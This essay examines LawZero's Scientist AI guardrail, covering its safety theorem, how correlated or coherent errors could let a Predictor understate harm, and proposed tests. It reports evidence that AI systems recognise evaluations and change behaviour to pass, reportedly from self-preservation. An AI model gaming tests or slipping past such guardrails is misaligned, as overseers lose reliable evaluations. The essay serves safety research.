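It is hard for the Predictor to give even one false "safe" verdict without contradicting or changing its other answers. In the backup script example, the posterior probability of data loss is 8.6% after the 3 a.m. request. Suppose the Predictor answers 0.5%. The Explainer may then propose the statement "an intruder has hijacked this account". If the Predictor correctly estimates the probability of hijacking, and of data loss with and without it, those estimates imply an 8.6% chance of data loss. The training objective penalises the conflict with 0.5%. The Predictor could avoid this penalty by lowering the probability of hijacking from 16.8% to 0.6%,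 but that may conflict with its answers about how common hijacking is and when intruders tend to strike.

Few networks would make all the necessary errors by chance. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this to the board game Go. If 1% of the available moves are good and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, random play wins with probability $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the guarantee protects against anything a randomly initialised network could achieve only with incredible luck.

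Training could still produce such a rare network if something rewarded progress towards it. LawZero therefore requires training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never favours a Predictor because of what its answers would bring about. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves one step left or right at a time, and is more likely to move right when the Predictor announces a higher chance of a right step. Left and right are interchangeable here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that pulls the number towards +5 from one side must pull it equally towards −5 from the other. It therefore cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, but it could still steer it to zero, which stays the same when left and right are swapped.

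Consequence invariance removes only one of the reasons a Predictor might understate harm. For example, a Predictor that answered 0.1% to every question would be consequence-invariant, but it would never trigger the guardrail because its answers for release and abstention would be identical.

### Theorem 5.26

In Theorem 5.26, the main safety theorem, a Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event H by more than a set amount, compared with always abstaining. The posterior determines the size of this rise, so the definition does not depend on the Predictor's own estimates or on why they are wrong.

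The theorem sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. It then uses two factors:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialisation.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within any band.

Let A be the set of dangerous Predictors and $\nu_t$ the distribution of Predictors after t steps of training, so that $\nu_0$ is the distribution at initialisation. The no-enrichment condition is the assumption that, for every band B and every step t,

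$$\nu_t(A \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(A \mid B) .$$

The theorem says that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is then at most the product of the two factors:

$$\nu_t(A) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

The proof takes one line. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by how often training ends up in each:

$$\nu_t(A) = \sum_B \nu_t(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le \sum_B C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(A \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}} .$$

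The last step holds because no band has an initial fraction above $R_{\text{shell}}$ and the weights add up to 1.

If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band at initialisation, and training can raise that fraction a thousandfold, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training can raise it a billionfold, the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how strong the case is that both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice.

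They illustrate $R_{\text{shell}}$ with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 initially healthy users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is

$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000} .$$

Bengio and colleagues add that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the actual fraction that make the whole pattern of errors, whether or not the errors are independent. But if they are not, the example gives no reason to expect that fraction to be tiny.

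### One mistaken estimate behind many answers

The 10,000 judgments might all depend on one latent statement, such as "confiding in a chatbot for hours a day makes people more vulnerable". A Predictor that gives this statement too low a probability could misjudge nearly every turn of every conversation.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 Predictors in the band makes this mistake and therefore misjudges all 10,000 turns. The others misjudge each turn independently with probability 0.9%. The error rate on any single turn is about 1%, as in LawZero's example, but the fraction that misjudge every turn is 1 in 1,000 instead of $10^{-20{,}000}$. One mistake is enough to misjudge every turn here, whereas Go requires a different good move in each position.

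The Predictor's answers can also be fully consistent and still understate harm. In the backup script example, suppose it puts the share of requests from hijacked accounts at 0.03% instead of the correct 1%, and all its other starting figures are correct. The 3 a.m. evidence then raises the probability of hijacking to 0.6%, and the probability of data loss comes out at 0.5% by either route. The Predictor's stated reasons support its false "safe" verdict. Without known answers, no consistency check can detect a coherent but wrong Predictor like this one.

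LawZero excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes from its argument. This mistake is honest, but its effects are coordinated, and the theorem's definition of danger would include it if the resulting harm were large enough. Bengio and colleagues accept this for a similar case, where a statement's meaning shifts in a way that hides harm. They argue that such shifts must be rare and that training does not favour them.

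LawZero wants a single latent fact to explain claims from many sources, and it requires predictions about the future to reuse causal mechanisms learned from the past. This should make the Predictor more consistent and help it learn from scattered evidence, but it also makes mistakes more likely to spread, because an error in one fact or mechanism affects every answer that relies on it.

An appendix to the paper gives a geometric reason for expecting dangerous Predictors to be rare. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with roughly one dimension per possible query. Suppose there are a billion dimensions, of which 10,000 matter for some harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. On average, those 10,000 dimensions account for 0.001% of the arrow's squared length. The chance that they account for ten times as much is below $10^{-30{,}000}$.

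However, a network computes its answers from shared internal features, so its errors are unlikely to be spread evenly over all directions. Suppose they vary in only 1,000 directions, each corresponding to an underlying estimate that affects many answers. One of these estimates is the frequency of hijacking. The chance that its direction accounts for at least ten times its average share of the error, and that the error lowers the estimate of harm, is about 1 in 1,300. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that harmful errors may not be rare if they line up with the directions in which Predictors of similar loss vary most.

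Training might also favour such mistakes without any signal about consequences. A network can get most answers right while ignoring a rare cause, and training that seldom samples it may not correct the error, as in the GFlowNet example. If one in a million Predictors in a band ignored hijacking at initialisation but one in ten did after training, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would have to be at least 100,000.

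The bands that contain untrained networks pose a further problem. Bengio and colleagues discuss setting up the network so that its answers start near 50%, which would make very low estimates of harm rare. But their guardrail compares two log-odds, which would then be almost equal. If the guardrail blocked only tenfold rises in the odds, it would let through every reply from a dangerous chatbot that the network was monitoring. Nearly every Predictor in such a band would then be dangerous, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be close to 1. The designers could avoid this by also blocking any action with a high estimated probability of harm, or by applying the bound only to the bands that trained Predictors reach. The appendix has a version of the bound that treats each band separately.

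### The effect on the training loss

A shared mistake should raise the training loss, and enough training should eventually remove it. How soon depends partly on how much the mistake raises the loss. Bengio and colleagues give no formula for the loss, so any figures are only illustrative.

Suppose the penalty for each query is the relative entropy between the posterior and the Predictor's answer. If every posterior is near 50% and every answer is off by one percentage point, the average loss is about 0.0002. Answering 0.5% when the posterior is 8.6% gives a penalty of 0.167, more than 800 times as large. How much such errors raise the average loss depends on how many training queries have them.

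| Share of training queries with the error | Added loss | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0017 | About nine times as high |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000017 | 8% higher |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000017 | 0.08% higher |

LawZero requires safety queries to have a minimum weight in training but doesn't say how much. The minimum applies to these queries as a whole, not to each cause of harm. If safety queries make up 1% of training, and the frequency of hijacking matters for 1% of those, it matters for 1 in 10,000 of all training queries. The loss then rises by 8%, the same as if all the other answers were off by 1.04 percentage points instead of 1. A developer watching the average loss probably wouldn't notice.

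LawZero's best reply is that a latent fact affects the answers to other queries besides those about harm. A Predictor that underestimates hijacking should also do worse at predicting login records, security reports and news stories. If 1 in 100 training queries were about how common hijacking is, an answer of 0.03% instead of 1% would more than double the average loss in this example.

This is a good reason to expect the Predictor to learn about well-documented dangers, but a much weaker reason to expect it to learn about a new method of attack that appears in only a few documents. The posterior may give such an attack a substantial probability because of what is known about similar ones, but few training queries would penalise a Predictor that ignored it.

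### Recognising test questions

Testers could also miss an error if the Predictor answered test questions differently from real ones. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems can do this. In 2025, Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem reported on reasoning models that detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. In 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues found that language models can recognise some kinds of noise in their own activations, including dropout, which developers use in training. This suggests that a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the most advanced systems know when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass, presumably out of a drive for self-preservation.

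A Predictor has less reason to do this. LawZero's training is designed to avoid giving it goals, and no reward depends on whether it passes a test. Each answer also depends only on the current query, so the Predictor can't keep track of what it has told a user or wait until the tests are over.

A query can still contain signs that it is a test. A test question might have round numbers and a tidy description of the accounts, while a real request includes pages of server logs and today's date. A network without memory could answer 8.6% to the first and 0.5% to the second. The software around the Predictor may also include earlier queries in the context, which gives the network some of the information it would otherwise lack without memory.

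The difference could come from ordinary inaccuracy on unfamiliar inputs, a problem that guard models already have. A tester can look for the difference without knowing its cause. They could hijack some of the accounts on an isolated system, then run real requests there, including the logs. If the Predictor detects hijacking much less often there than in tidy questions with equally strong evidence, its results on the tidy questions are not a reliable guide to how it will perform in use.

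### Knowledge that a model cannot put into words

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. A network may contain information that its answers do not reflect, because it has learned to answer as a person would. For instance, its internal features might distinguish hijacked accounts from ordinary ones even though its risk estimates are low for both.

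Bengio and colleagues reply that the problem is easier when latent variables are statements in ordinary language. A user can ask directly whether an account is hijacked, and the Explainer has to output its reasons in words.

They accept that this is only a partial solution, since some of the network's information may be impossible to put into words. A hidden process in the network could then steer its answers. They argue that such a process would either show up in the stated explanations or require a coordinated pattern of errors, which Theorem 5.26 is meant to make unlikely. The second part of this argument depends on the claim that such patterns are rare.

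Bengio describes the remaining problem as an asymmetry. With enough data and computation, the system might omit something it has inferred, but its confident answers would be reliable. The guardrail would block an action unless the system could confidently estimate that the risk was below the limit. This is a sensible rule, but it depends on the Predictor having low confidence when it should. A Predictor with limited training could confidently estimate the probability of hijacking at 0.03% and be wrong.

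Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, asked whether a system that learned facts mainly from mathematics and science would be any good at psychology. Bengio answered that it would fail by being uncertain, with probabilities far from 0 and 1. That would make a guardrail more cautious if it used a fixed limit on the probability of harm, but not if it compared log-odds. He also expects the system to report its confidence in each answer, which would help if those reports were accurate.

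The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* criticizes the plan as a whole, arguing that a system can't learn what causes what by observing data without acting. This is a serious concern because a guardrail has to estimate the effect of an action. Bengio answers that the training data can include records of what other agents did and what happened next. Such records would be most useful for actions similar to ones that somebody has already tried.

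The post also warns that a model trained on human text could learn to play a malicious character. Bengio and colleagues reply that their Predictor treats text as something to explain instead of imitate. If the evidence pointed to a malicious agent, they say, the posterior would assign that agent's harms a high probability. Comments on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) are mainly about whether Scientist AI could compete with other systems. One commenter, Linch, doubts that a system built for prediction could match agents that act directly.

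### Tests that can refute but not certify

Several of LawZero's proposed tests are meant to check whether the Predictor interprets statements as people do. They test paraphrase, translation, entailment and contradiction, and use pairs that separate a fact from a claim about it. Bengio said in 2025 that he could not completely rule out a drift in the meaning of latent variables, and suggested comparing the Predictor's interpretation with an ordinary language model's. The 2026 paper, which proposes these tests, argues that a hidden meaning would fit the data badly because the same words have to explain evidence from many sources and languages.

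These tests could show that a Predictor repeats vendors' claims or misunderstands "data loss". But a Predictor that understood every word and gave hijacking a probability of 0.03% could still pass them all.

LawZero's other proposal is to test the rarity claim itself. Developers would train many Predictors from independent random starting points, group them by loss, and search each group for dangerous ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band of loss would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small. If the search covered only trained Predictors, a large $C_{\text{bad}}$ could also explain the result, but either way the bound would be too weak to be useful.

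Even if a perfect search found no dangerous Predictor among 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the dangerous fraction would be about 1%, far above one in a billion. Bengio and colleagues say that such searches can refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are that rare but cannot establish it on their own. They suggest adding structural arguments or using methods from statistical physics to sample networks with a given loss.

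The search also needs a way to recognise a dangerous Predictor. The definition uses the exact posterior, which nobody can compute for realistic harms, so testers would need a substitute such as staged attacks. They could also train several hundred small networks in a small artificial world where the posterior is computable, and check whether those that underestimate one harm tend to underestimate related harms too. If their errors were correlated, multiplying separate error rates as in the chatbot example would be badly misleading.

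A related test would look for signs that training favours dangerous Predictors. Among Predictors with similar loss, researchers would check whether features that affect training, such as gradient size, predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.

Bengio estimates that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars, so hundreds of runs are realistic only for small models. He told 80,000 Hours that LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about ten billion weights from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model would be cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee, because the rarity argument assumes a random starting point. A pretrained model may already have learned the kind of coordinated behaviour that the theorem treats as rare.
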